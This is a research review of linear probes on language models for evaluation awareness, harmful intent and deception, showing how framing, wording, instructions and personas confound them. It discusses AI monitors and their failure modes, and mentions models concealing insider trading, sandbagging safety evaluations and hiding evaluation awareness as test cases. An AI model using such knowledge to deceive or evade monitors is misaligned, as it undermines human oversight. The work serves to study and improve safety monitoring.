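Whereas Devbunova varied the prompts that a probe has to classify, Noël varied the prompts that define the probe. Noël wrapped identical task text in each of twelve passages. Six announce an evaluation, such as a safety certification or a trial watched by human supervisors, and six describe ordinary use, such as a private chat or a coding assistant. Each pairing of an evaluation passage with an ordinary-use passage gives a difference-of-means direction, for a total of 36 directions per model.

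Noël scored each direction on stages_oversight with the measure Chaudhary and colleagues used, distance from 0.5 at the best layer. Noël then correlated the scores with the logarithm of model size across four Qwen2.5 models. Three of the 36 results appear below. They use the same supervised-trial passage and differ only in the passage for ordinary use.

| Ordinary-use passage | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
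|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service answering an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that awareness grows with size if they used the first passage, but that it shrinks if they used the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939; 21 were positive and 15 were negative.

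A correlation over four points can be extreme by chance, and some of the differences in the table are small, so Noël split the test prompts in half and computed each framing's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for the halved data, so most of the variation in slope comes from the framing rather than from the choice of test prompts. Positive and negative trends also appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. The trend was positive for 67 percent of framings in Qwen3 and 83 percent in OLMo-2, which suggests that larger models may tend to score higher, at least in OLMo-2.

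The directions also depend on the framing. Noël compared them by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions built from the same pair of passages, but on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of passages had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The first figure is less impressive than it sounds because the task text is the same on both sides, so its effect mostly cancels in the subtraction and leaves the effect of the passage. A single task was enough to recover a direction at 0.99. But the second figure is far from zero, while unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would be almost perpendicular. Noël estimates that 27 percent of the variance in the directions is common to all the framings, 40 percent is specific to the evaluation passage and 32 percent to the ordinary-use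 passage. The common part may represent being tested, or something else that the evaluation passages share, such as talk of scrutiny and standards.

### How many framings a comparison needs

In the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models account for 0.8 percent of the variance in the score. Noël analyses the rest with generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory that treats each choice in a measurement as a possible source of variance. The same problem arises in an essay exam when different questions suit different students, because the ranking then depends on which question the examiner sets. Setting more questions reduces this dependence, but marking the same essay more carefully does not.

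The generalizability coefficient says how reliably a design ranks the things it measures, from 0 for no reliability to 1 for a perfect ranking. Noël's formula for ranking models is

G = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models. F is the variance that arises because different framings favour different models, and k is the number of framings. I is the corresponding variance for test items, and n is the number of blocks of items. R is the remaining variance. A framing that raises every model's score equally doesn't enter the formula, since it doesn't change the ranking.

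With one framing and one sample of items, which is the usual practice, the coefficient is 0.018. Adding items shrinks I/n and R/(kn) but not F/k, and F is 13.4 times as large as I. If M is set to 1, Noël's results imply that F is about 46 and I about 3.4. With one framing and unlimited items, the coefficient can't exceed 1/(1 + 46), or about 0.021. With unlimited framings and Noël's four blocks of items, it could reach 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or about 0.54.

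Even 0.54 falls short of the conventional standard of 0.80, so on these estimates a study would need more items as well as more framings. Noël's more practical figure of about nine framings rests on the favourable assumption that the models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102 across the four models, but the models' averages over all 36 framings span only 0.023. The figure also depends on counting the 36 pairs as unrelated framings. Treating the evaluation passage and the ordinary-use passage as separate factors raises the requirement to 56 evaluation passages.

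Variance estimates from four models are rough, and the other two families gave less extreme ones. In OLMo-2, differences between models accounted for 13.1 percent of the variance and the coefficient for a single framing was 0.263, so ten framings would be enough even without the favourable assumption. In all three families, however, the interaction between framing and model accounted for more variance than differences between models did.

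Noël attributes the disagreement between Chaudhary and Manek to their choice of framing, since both published trends fall within the range of the 36 framings. That explanation is doubtful, because both groups appear to have built their directions from the same 203 yes-or-no questions. However, they tested mostly different models and may have processed the prompts differently, which can have a large effect. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the published descriptions but differed in details such as the layers to search, the treatment of blank tokens and the encoding of line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than any other component.

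Part of the scaling result survived when Noël estimated how much of each score came from the luck of picking the best of many layers and subtracted it. The correlation between score and model size in Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Luck made up about 30 percent of the typical score but barely grew with model size. However, the correction deals only with the choice of layer. The remaining correlation still depends on one set of contrasting questions, and Noël could not compare it with content-free directions, which would have required running all 15 models again. Two of the score files that the two groups released also seem to have layers and items swapped, and the sign of a published trend depends on which order is correct.

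Noël's results give less support to Manek's finding about the best layer. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across 26 percent of the network in the typical model and up to 83 percent in one, because many layers scored almost equally well. The best layer may still shift with model size, but picking the single highest-scoring layer can't establish that. Among the Qwen models that Chaudhary and colleagues left out, the smaller ones outscored the larger ones under exactly half of Noël's framings. If training on benchmarks had inflated their scores, this pattern should have appeared under every framing.

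### Matched pairs

Heidari and colleagues respond to the worry about format. Each of their 16 matched pairs presents the same task twice, once as a conversation with a real user and once as a conversation with an AI evaluator. They argue that this matching makes surface features unlikely to dominate the direction.

Matching keeps the task's topic and length out of the direction. But Noël's pairs also share their task text, byte for byte, and the directions still differed between framings. Matching leaves in everything that differs between the two prompts, including the particular words for "evaluator" and "user". All 16 pairs use the same kind of announcement, so they can't show how much the direction depends on it.

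Heidari and colleagues also found that in Nemotron3-49B, with scores averaged over tokens, the direction ranked honesty-benchmark prompts and user conversations in the opposite order from the one that maths and trivia benchmarks had suggested. This points to a further problem, because a direction for being tested should put all three benchmarks on the same side of user conversations.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested the same 16 pairs more strictly in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it takes a prompt for an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The sign labels each prompt by how the model treated it rather than by its source. They could then compare marked and unmarked prompts within a single dataset, where distinguishing benchmarks from chats does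 not help a probe.

One study used the original model to build four directions from contrasting prompts, then read them in the trained model just before it began to reason. Each direction had a median AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56 over four datasets, and all four fell below 0.5 on real user conversations. The direction built from 16 prompt pairs reached 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but each BBH prompt in the test opened with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The best probe in the study, with a median of 0.661, came from reasoning traces in which the original model had mentioned being tested.

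This evidence comes from one model with unusual training, and the sign is an imperfect label. It appeared on nearly all MMLU questions but only 5 percent of HarmBench requests, so the trained model may mostly recognise exam-style questions. The model also responds to more than format. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the sign's rate on the same MMLU questions fell from 99.7 to 0.1 percent.

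The directions seem to carry some of the intended meaning, because adding them to a model's activations changes its behaviour. When Donnelly and colleagues pushed activations towards the evaluation side of the 16-pair direction, the sign appeared on 37.5 percent of user conversations, up from 14.8 percent. Pushing the other way cut it to 0.9 percent. Heidari and colleagues could make models talk more about being tested, although the probe's score on a prompt barely predicted whether a model would do so on its own. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers and changed its results on three tasks, while random vectors did not.

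A direction that works for steering may not work for detection. Steering adds a large amount of the direction to the activations, and even a partial match with the model's own representation of evaluation awareness may be enough. A detector compares natural prompts, whose activations also vary along the direction because of their format, opening word and subject.

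## Topic and vocabulary in probes for harmful intent

A probe for harmful intent should respond to what a person wants to do, but harmful and harmless training prompts usually come from different collections, so they differ in subject and phrasing as well as intent. The corpus in *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typos affect probes, mixes 29 public datasets. Its harmless prompts cover coding, customer support and creative writing, while its malicious prompts cover scam messages, unsafe requests and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). Mixing sources makes it harder for a probe to rely on any one source's quirks, but the probe could still classify many of these prompts by subject rather than intent.

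Sets of harmful and harmless prompts can differ in something as small as a full stop. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a set of everyday ones. In the copies used, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so final punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed this punctuation before training any probes.

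### Near-perfect accuracy, then near-total misses

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues tested how much such differences matter. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, on last-layer activations at the last token. Accuracy was above 98 percent when the training and test prompts came from the same two datasets, one harmful and one harmless. They then trained probes on the harmless set Alpaca and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on unfamiliar datasets. For Gemma 3 27B, accuracy fell from 99.4 percent on familiar data to zero on HarmBench, another harmful set. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

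"Accuracy" has a different meaning on each test set, because most of the sets contain only one class.

| Test set | Contents | What accuracy counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | Both classes | Correct classifications | Above 98% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | Prompts flagged | 0–30.5% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | Prompts flagged | 0.4–43.4% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | Harmless | Prompts passed | 79.2–95.2% |
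| Harmful prompts with harmless content swapped in | Harmless | Prompts passed | 8.0–37.0% |
| The swapped prompts, reworded | Harmless | Prompts passed | 82.7–100% |

A probe that flags no HarmBench prompts may still carry information about harm. If the new dataset shifts every score down, all the HarmBench prompts could fall below the threshold while scoring higher than the Dolly prompts. AUROC would have shown whether they did, but the team reported only accuracy.

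Naive Bayes classifiers using only counts of words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 percent on the familiar data, mostly above 95. As with any surface baseline, this shows that the labels could have been predicted from wording. The team did not test these classifiers on the unfamiliar datasets, so it's unclear whether they would have failed in the same way.

The fifth and sixth rows of the table come from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep the sentence frame, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged most of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts, the probes classified nearly all of them as harmless. The team concluded that the probes had learned the phrasing of harmful prompts rather than their meaning.

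The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks from the numbers. One probe passed 24.5 percent of the altered HarmBench prompts as harmless, which is 49 of the full 200. A held-out fifth would contain 40 prompts, and no whole number out of 40 gives 24.5 percent. The team therefore seems to have tested on altered versions of the training prompts too, and a probe is likely to flag a close copy of a prompt it was trained to treat as harmful. The team also did not test a control set of prompts that were reworded but still harmful. If GPT-4o's style lowers a prompt's score whatever the content, the probes would have passed those as well.

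A separate test used XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests with alarming words in them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of these harmless requests.

When asked directly, three models correctly classified between 96.5 and 100 percent of prompts as harmful or harmless in each of four datasets. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) use this ability by adding a short instruction to classify the request and probing the activation that follows it. They tested each harmful dataset with a probe that had not been trained on it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction raised the AUROC on HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91, and the average gain over nine datasets was 3.8 points. Asking the model to sort requests into two meaningless classes, A and B, gave a gain of 3.6 points, so most of the benefit came from asking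 for any classification.

David and Fomin also cite earlier work by Fomin in which classifiers lost 8 to 16 AUROC points on unfamiliar datasets, but features that identified the dataset did not causally explain the loss. A drop in AUROC on new data is therefore not enough to show that a probe used a shortcut.

### Questions and commands

Grammar might explain many of the misses on HarmBench and AdvBench. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, and BeaverTailsEval seems to consist largely of them too, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench contain mostly commands. A probe could therefore do very well in training by flagging questions, but it would then miss harmful commands.

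Wang and colleagues' comparison of layers fits this explanation, although they did not count questions and commands. Probes on the first layer, trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca, were already 94 to 98 percent accurate on familiar data. At that depth, the last token's activation contains little context and mostly reflects the token itself, which in a question is usually a question mark.

Grammatical form explains the results on Dolly less well. Dolly also contains many questions, but the probes flagged only 5 to 21 percent of its prompts, so they must have used something besides form, perhaps subject. Form also can't explain the experiment with swapped content, because both classes were mostly commands when AdvBench and HarmBench supplied the harmful training prompts. A direct test would be to train a probe on BeaverTailsEval and check whether it flags harmful questions from another source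 but misses the same requests written as commands.

Llorente-Saguer's probes allow a fairer comparison because they were trained on harmful commands from AdvBench and harmless commands from Alpaca. Across 12 models, they separated HarmBench from Alpaca with a mean AUROC of 0.961, and JailbreakBench, another harmful set, from Alpaca with a mean of 0.962. Matching the grammar may have helped, but the study differs from *False Sense of Security* in other ways. Its main models have at most 1.3 billion parameters, it pools activations over all tokens, and it reports AUROC instead of accuracy. HarmBench also covers many of the same subjects as AdvBench, so a probe that detected only those subjects would transfer well too.

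These probes separated HarmBench prompts from XSTest's harmless prompts with a score of 0.979. This made XSTest a slightly easier test, although it was meant to be harder because its harmless prompts contain alarming words. This is probably because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different datasets. Many XSTest prompts are questions, so grammar or style may have helped the probes despite the alarming words. A fair test of vocabulary needs harmful and harmless prompts written to the same pattern.

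### Removing the predictive words

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that its probes had an AUROC of 1.0 on the original prompts, but that removing the most predictive words cut this to below 0.10 on several language models.

An AUROC this low means that the probe still carries information about the label but ranks the two classes in reverse. A probe with no such information would have an AUROC of 0.5. Reversing the sign of every score would turn an AUROC of 0.10 into 0.90. For directions fitted without labels, whose sign is arbitrary, Llorente-Saguer reports an "effective AUROC", the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. This correction would not help a monitor in use, because the operator wouldn't know that the ranking had flipped, and the monitor would mostly flag harmless prompts.

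The inversion also suggests that the editing did more than remove a cue. In the equation h = βy + γb + noise, deleting the telling words sets b to 0 for every prompt, so a probe that relied only on those words would give both classes the same average score and have an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the edited prompts still differ along the probe's direction, but with the classes reversed. The deletions may have left harmful prompts shorter or more broken than harmless ones, or the remaining words may have been more typical of the opposite class. The result is strong evidence that these probes depend on wording, but it does not show that the activations contain no other information about intent.

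As a remedy, the paper proposes Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains the probe on pairs of prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in intent. Words that occur equally often in both classes can't predict the label. In a small pilot, this approach did substantially better than standard probes on pairs with shared vocabulary. That test favors a probe trained on such pairs, so the method still needs to be tested on harmful requests from other sources.

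### Prompts that share a vocabulary

The most thorough comparison of this kind is Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. It uses all of XSTest, whose 200 harmful prompts repeat the alarming words of its 250 harmless ones. For example, "How can I kill a person?" is the harmful counterpart of the Python question. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping harmless prompts with their harmful counterparts, and always tested the probe on a group it had not been trained on.

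Probes on four base models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93. The best text-only classifier, which used short character sequences, reached 0.73, and prompt length alone was close to chance at 0.51. The probes also beat this text classifier in every group on every model, which is good evidence that they use more than the presence of particular words.

Still, the text classifier had to learn what every word implied from fewer than 450 prompts, whereas the language model had already learned in training that a person and a process are different kinds of thing. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from information about word meanings rather than information about the user's intent. A classifier on sentence embeddings would have been a stricter baseline.

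The probes' lead over the text classifier shrank when Tsatsos applied them to OR-Bench, a benchmark whose harmless prompts sound harmful. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the classifier. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was too small to be conclusive. At their default threshold, the probes caught 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless ones. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so a few of these false alarms may be reasonable.

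Thresholds did not transfer between datasets either. A threshold that caught 90 percent of XSTest's harmful prompts in Tsatsos's tests caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A similar failure to transfer could partly explain the near-zero results in *False Sense of Security*.

### Reducing false alarms

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that false alarms come partly from how a probe combines evidence. Their probe monitors conversations about biological and chemical weapons. It scores each token as the model writes and averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. An earlier method gave most weight in training to the highest-scoring windows, so a single technical term could decide the outcome. Adding harmless conversations from the same field to the training data had not solved the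 problem.

The new method trains on the average of the K highest windows:

z = (1/K) Σ z̄ₜ

Here z̄ₜ is the average score in the window ending at token t, the sum runs over the K highest windows, and K is 8. A second term in the training objective penalises uneven window scores in harmless conversations. The first change gives limited protection against a single extreme token. Neighbouring windows overlap, so one such token raises 16 of them at once and could account for all eight of the highest. The penalty targets these spikes more directly.

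On the biological test sets with Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised AUROC only from 0.974 to 0.982. The improvement was much larger at the low false-alarm rates required in deployment. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, He and colleagues report that the method caught 35.55 percent more harmful conversations than the earlier method.

Another test set contained 448 clearly innocent prompts written around 64 alarming biological terms, such as crossword clues and typo corrections. Every probe scored lower on these prompts, and so did a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, so the problem is not specific to linear probes. The new method still beat the earlier one by 1.5 to 2.7 AUROC points, but it still made errors on long expert conversations and on requests for strategy in a game about spreading a virus.

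The same team also showed that the probes can work without the original words in the text. They encoded conversations with five simple ciphers, and AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.64. After they fine-tuned the language model to read each cipher, the unchanged probe scored 0.97 to 0.99. The probe must be using what the model has decoded rather than the spelling. However, a decoded message still contains the names of pathogens, so the experiment does not separate intent from topic.

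*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) describes a detector called HERALD, which fits a separate harm direction at every layer and measures how strongly the last token's activation points along each one. A small classifier then uses seven features of the resulting sequence of scores, such as the layer at which the score first becomes high and how steadily it rises. Its average false-alarm rate over seven ordinary benchmarks was between 1.1 and 1.4 percent, depending on the model.

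HERALD's results on XSTest are more informative. Its F1 scores, which reflect both missed prompts and false alarms, were 90.8 to 95.8 with the standard training data and 83.8 to 87.3 with a different training dataset, Aegis. If the test used all 450 prompts, even the lowest score allows false alarms on at most about 29 percent of the harmless ones. That is well below the 40 to 80 percent in *False Sense of Security*, so a probe need not raise many false alarms on alarming words. But HERALD's directions contribute less to its performance than its overall scores suggest. With random directions in their place, the average F1 over eight benchmarks was still 77 to 80, compared with 86 to 89 for the fitted directions on the same three models.

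### Ordinary benchmarks as harmless data

HERALD's seven ordinary benchmarks include Alpaca, coding tasks, school mathematics and exam questions. They can show whether a probe would disrupt everyday use, but they hardly test whether it confuses alarming subjects with harmful intent. A probe that flagged every mention of a weapon would flag almost none of these prompts. Tsatsos found that the probes that flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts flagged no more than 3 percent of Alpaca's. HERALD made most of its errors on Alpaca, where it falsely flagged 3 to 6 percent of prompts, and made none on the coding and mathematics tasks.

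A probe can score well against harmless text on a similar subject because the format differs from that of the harmful text. He et al. tested their chemical-weapons probe on Llama-3.1-8B with the same harmful conversations and several harmless sets, measuring AUROC only over false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent. The probe scored 99.9 against exam questions in chemistry, biology and physics, 87.6 against random chats on other subjects, and 68.0 against chats about chemistry. The exam questions were the easiest to separate despite sharing the scientific vocabulary, probably because they look nothing like a conversation. The choice of harmless data changed the score by about 32 points, while the new training method improved it by 4 points on the chemistry chats.

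The right mixture of harmless data depends on who will use the system. If a share q of harmless requests concerns alarming subjects, the overall false-alarm rate is

f = (1 − q)f₀ + qf₁

where f₀ is the rate on ordinary requests and f₁ the rate on alarming ones. Suppose f₀ is 1 percent and f₁ is 35 percent, roughly in line with Tsatsos's results. In a general chat service where 1 percent of harmless requests sound alarming, the probe flags about 1.3 percent of harmless requests overall. In a service for biology laboratories, where the share might be 20 percent, it flags 7.8 percent, and most of those alarms fall on researchers asking about their own work.

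## Instructions and personas in probes for honesty and deception

Training a deception probe requires examples of a model misleading someone, and the easiest way to get them is to tell the model to be dishonest or to play a dishonest character. The instruction is then correlated with the label throughout the data, as multiple-choice formatting often is in data for evaluation awareness.

### The same facts under two instructions

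The standard recipe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). They inserted each true fact as the model's answer to two prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "dishonest". They then trained a logistic regression on the activations over the answer to predict which prompt came before it, leaving out the last five tokens of each answer. As *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* explains, this means the probe is trained on activations from "The blue whale is the...", before the statement has turned out to be true or false.

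Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports that these probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception outside their training data. The tests included a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. These scenarios look nothing like the training prompts, so the probes must have learned more than the words of the two instructions. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cautioned that their probe responds partly to whether the scenario is related to deception, not only to whether the answer is deceptive. It sometimes fired on completely honest answers.

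This can happen because the label records only which instruction the prompt contained. The training data contain no lies, since every inserted fact is true. An instruction to be dishonest is meant to make the model represent an intention to deceive, using the same representation as when it deceives of its own accord. But the instruction also introduces dishonesty as a topic and gives the model a character to play. The intention, the topic and the character all predict the label perfectly, so we can't tell from the training data which one the probe uses.

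If the model writes its own answers, the instruction and the lie can come apart, because models don't always obey. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often they agree when both instructions occur equally often:

a = ½[(1 − q₀) + q₁]

Here q₀ is the share of false answers under the honest instruction, q₁ is the share under the dishonest one, and a is the share of examples in which the label "told to lie" matches the label "lied". Jayabahu measured these rates in a game where the model learns a secret value and a rival asks for it. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so a was 1 and no test on those data could distinguish the two labels. Llama-3.1-8B answered falsely 11.8 percent of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8 percent under the dishonest one, so a was 0.785. The labels differed in about a fifth of its examples, which could therefore help distinguish a lie detector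 from an instruction detector. To collect 25 such examples, a researcher would need about 500 answers when a is 0.95 and 2,500 when it is 0.99.

With inserted facts, the answer is equally true under both instructions, so q₀ equals q₁, a is exactly 0.5, and the label carries no information about whether the statement is false. This is deliberate, because the recipe targets the intention to deceive, but it makes success on the training task weak evidence of lie detection. Jayabahu showed this by inserting answers that mention no value and so cannot be lies. Probes still separated the two instructions, with an AUROC of at least 0.989, or 0.66 to 0.95 when the test used new wordings and new rounds of the game.

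### Two explanations for the effect of the prompt

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes with this recipe on Gemma 2 9B, varying four choices. They scored every probe on the same examples from three deception datasets and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. They then repeated the analysis on a larger model.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
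|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Selection of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the team varied each choice. On Gemma they tried only three layers, all in the middle or later part of the network, so layer choice might have had a larger share with a wider range. Still, the gap between the instruction pair and everything else is very large.

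Natarajan and colleagues argue that there are several kinds of deception and that each instruction pair picks out a different one. They wrote pairs for 16 kinds, including white lies, bluffing and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The default pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, but scored only 0.374 on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly. A single pair chosen on separate validation examples averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper bound because the team used the test labels to choose.

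Confounding could also explain these results. Two instruction pairs may differ in tone, forcefulness, or how strongly they suggest role-play, and a probe trained on either pair would pick up some of these differences. Its score on a dataset would then depend on which of those differences correlate with lying in that dataset. Noël's framings had a similar effect on probes for evaluation awareness.

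In one of the team's examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about software faults in the 737 MAX. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies did not. The team suggests that the default probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. If so, it partly measures whether the model is doing what its role requires.

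The prompt can matter this much even with only one kind of deception, as in Jayabahu's game, where the model is told to give an ally a secret value and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B these instructions in 14 wordings and, for each wording, trained a new probe on the ally rounds to recover the true value. On the rival rounds, the AUROCs of these probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained with one reference wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. The activations therefore encoded the true value under every wording, and most of the spread came from retraining the probe. These were truth probes rather than instruction-pair probes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

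Natarajan and colleagues tried to test their explanation by prompting the model to produce or avoid each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 kinds, where chance would give about 3, and it beat the default probe for 12. But the two classes in these tests again differed by an instruction. This instruction was worded differently from the one used to train the matching probe but had a similar meaning, so the probe could have scored well by detecting the instruction.

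They also trained probes on instructions to do harmless things, such as joking or role-playing, and these probes' scores clustered separately from those of the deception probes. This result fits their view better, since the deception probes seem to share something more specific than a reaction to unusual instructions. Both explanations may be partly right. To tell them apart, a test needs honest and dishonest answers given under the same instruction.

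### True and false answers under one persona

Von Klinski and colleagues built a test of this sort from 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with the facts. Some are real-world types, such as an astrologer, and others come from fiction or history, such as a citizen of Star Trek's Federation or a medieval physician. Three models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 responses. The team kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and incorrectly in character, and one author checked the responses by hand.

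Because the system prompt reveals the label in that form, the team also placed both answers after the persona's prompt. For example, two copies of a conversation include an instruction to be a staunch conspiracy theorist. One contains the assistant's answer that the Moon landing was real, and the other the persona's answer that the government filmed it on a set.

They ran eight published probes on these data, along with a version of one of them adapted to chat. As described in the first section, the instruction-pair probe fell below chance on Llama 3.3 70B. On the same model, a probe by Alan Cooney and colleagues fell further, from an AUROC of 0.901 to 0.328. This probe reads the activation where the model replies yes or no to the question "Did you lie?", which follows each answer. If the model stays in character as a flat-earther, it might well admit to lying after calling the Earth a globe.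 That would explain a score below chance, although the team did not test this idea.

The score of a probe trained on DolusChat, a large set of paired honest and dishonest replies, fell only from 0.906 to 0.901. Both replies in each training pair follow the same system prompt and question, so the prompt can't predict the label. This is probably part of the reason the score fell so little.

Unnatural text alone doesn't explain the probes' failures. The persona would never have written the truthful answers, so that text was unnatural for the model. But when the team placed both answers under the assistant's prompt, where the false answers are the unnatural ones, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 and the instruction-pair probe 0.819. It seems to matter whether the unnatural answer is the true one or the false one.

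### Likelihood, belief and obedience

Under a persona prompt, the true answer is less likely and less obedient than the false answer, and it contradicts the persona's beliefs. In ordinary data, true answers tend to be likely and obedient. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote separate tests for likelihood, obedience and agreement with the persona's beliefs. In each test, the factor always favours the false answer.

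The likelihood test is a quiz in which each wrong answer earns a point. After many rounds in which nearly all of the model's answers are wrong, the next question is whether 11 is a prime number. "No" is now more likely than "Yes", and the team confirmed that the false answer was more likely in every example.

In the persona-belief test, the model plays a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, therefore contradicts the persona's belief without breaking any instruction.

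In the obedience test, which the team calls compliance, the instruction is to give a number in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer, (13), breaks this instruction, and the incorrect answer, [11], follows it.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with higher scores meaning that the probe ranks true answers as more honest.

| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Obedience |
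|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

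The obedience test produced the worst failures. Every earlier probe but one scored below chance on it, and that one ranked answers backwards on several of the other tests. The probes generally gave higher honesty scores to wrong answers that followed instructions than to right answers that disobeyed them.

However, obedience can't fully explain the failures under a shared persona. The DolusChat probe scored almost as low as possible on the obedience test but 0.901 with the personas. The probe trained on facts in chat format shows the same mismatch. Perhaps putting a number in the wrong brackets and stepping out of character affect the activations in different ways.

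The mismatch was reversed for Gemma 4 31B, where the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 when the answers shared a persona prompt. None of the three factors, at least as these tests measure them, explains that failure. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounders not yet found.

### Adding examples where obeying means answering falsely

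The last row of the table shows the team's fix. They started with true and false statements about city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols, in both affirmative and negated form. They then added questions with a system prompt instructing the model to answer incorrectly. In one example, the model is told always to answer "No" and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies and label "Yes" as honest. The model assigns more than 99 percent of the probability to the obedient false reply, so these examples reverse the usual pattern by making the honest reply both unlikely and disobedient.

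The added examples seem to account for the improvement. The team trained only on cities and translations, the topics of the earlier chat-format probe, and added the forced answers. The score under a shared persona rose from 0.885 to 0.975, and the obedience score rose from 0.105 to 1.000.

The three kinds of example have equal weight, so the design is crossed but not balanced. If a request to state a fact counts as a request for a true one, two thirds of the honest examples and one third of the dishonest ones obey. In the formula β + γ(p₁ − p₀), p₁ − p₀ is therefore 1/3, and a difference-of-means direction would contain a third of the effect of obedience. The team used logistic regression, which can find a direction that depends less on obedience because both classes contain obedient and disobedient examples.

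The perfect scores on the likelihood and obedience tests show that the training worked as intended, but they are not independent evidence of robustness, because the team trained the probe against these two factors. The persona data also reverse both factors, so the score of 0.976 partly reflects the same training. It does show that the training's effect carries over to considerably different content, from chemical symbols to flat-earthers. The persona-belief score is more independent evidence, since no training example involves a persona.

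The repaired probe had less of an advantage on other models. On Gemma 3 27B it scored 0.900 under a shared persona, below the DolusChat probe's 0.934. Fictional characters were the hardest personas, and the score for a wizard from Harry Potter was only 0.693 on that model. The team suggests that models may have been trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts from the stories become entangled with facts about reality. All the conversations also have a single turn, whereas a model in real use may drift into a persona over a long exchange.

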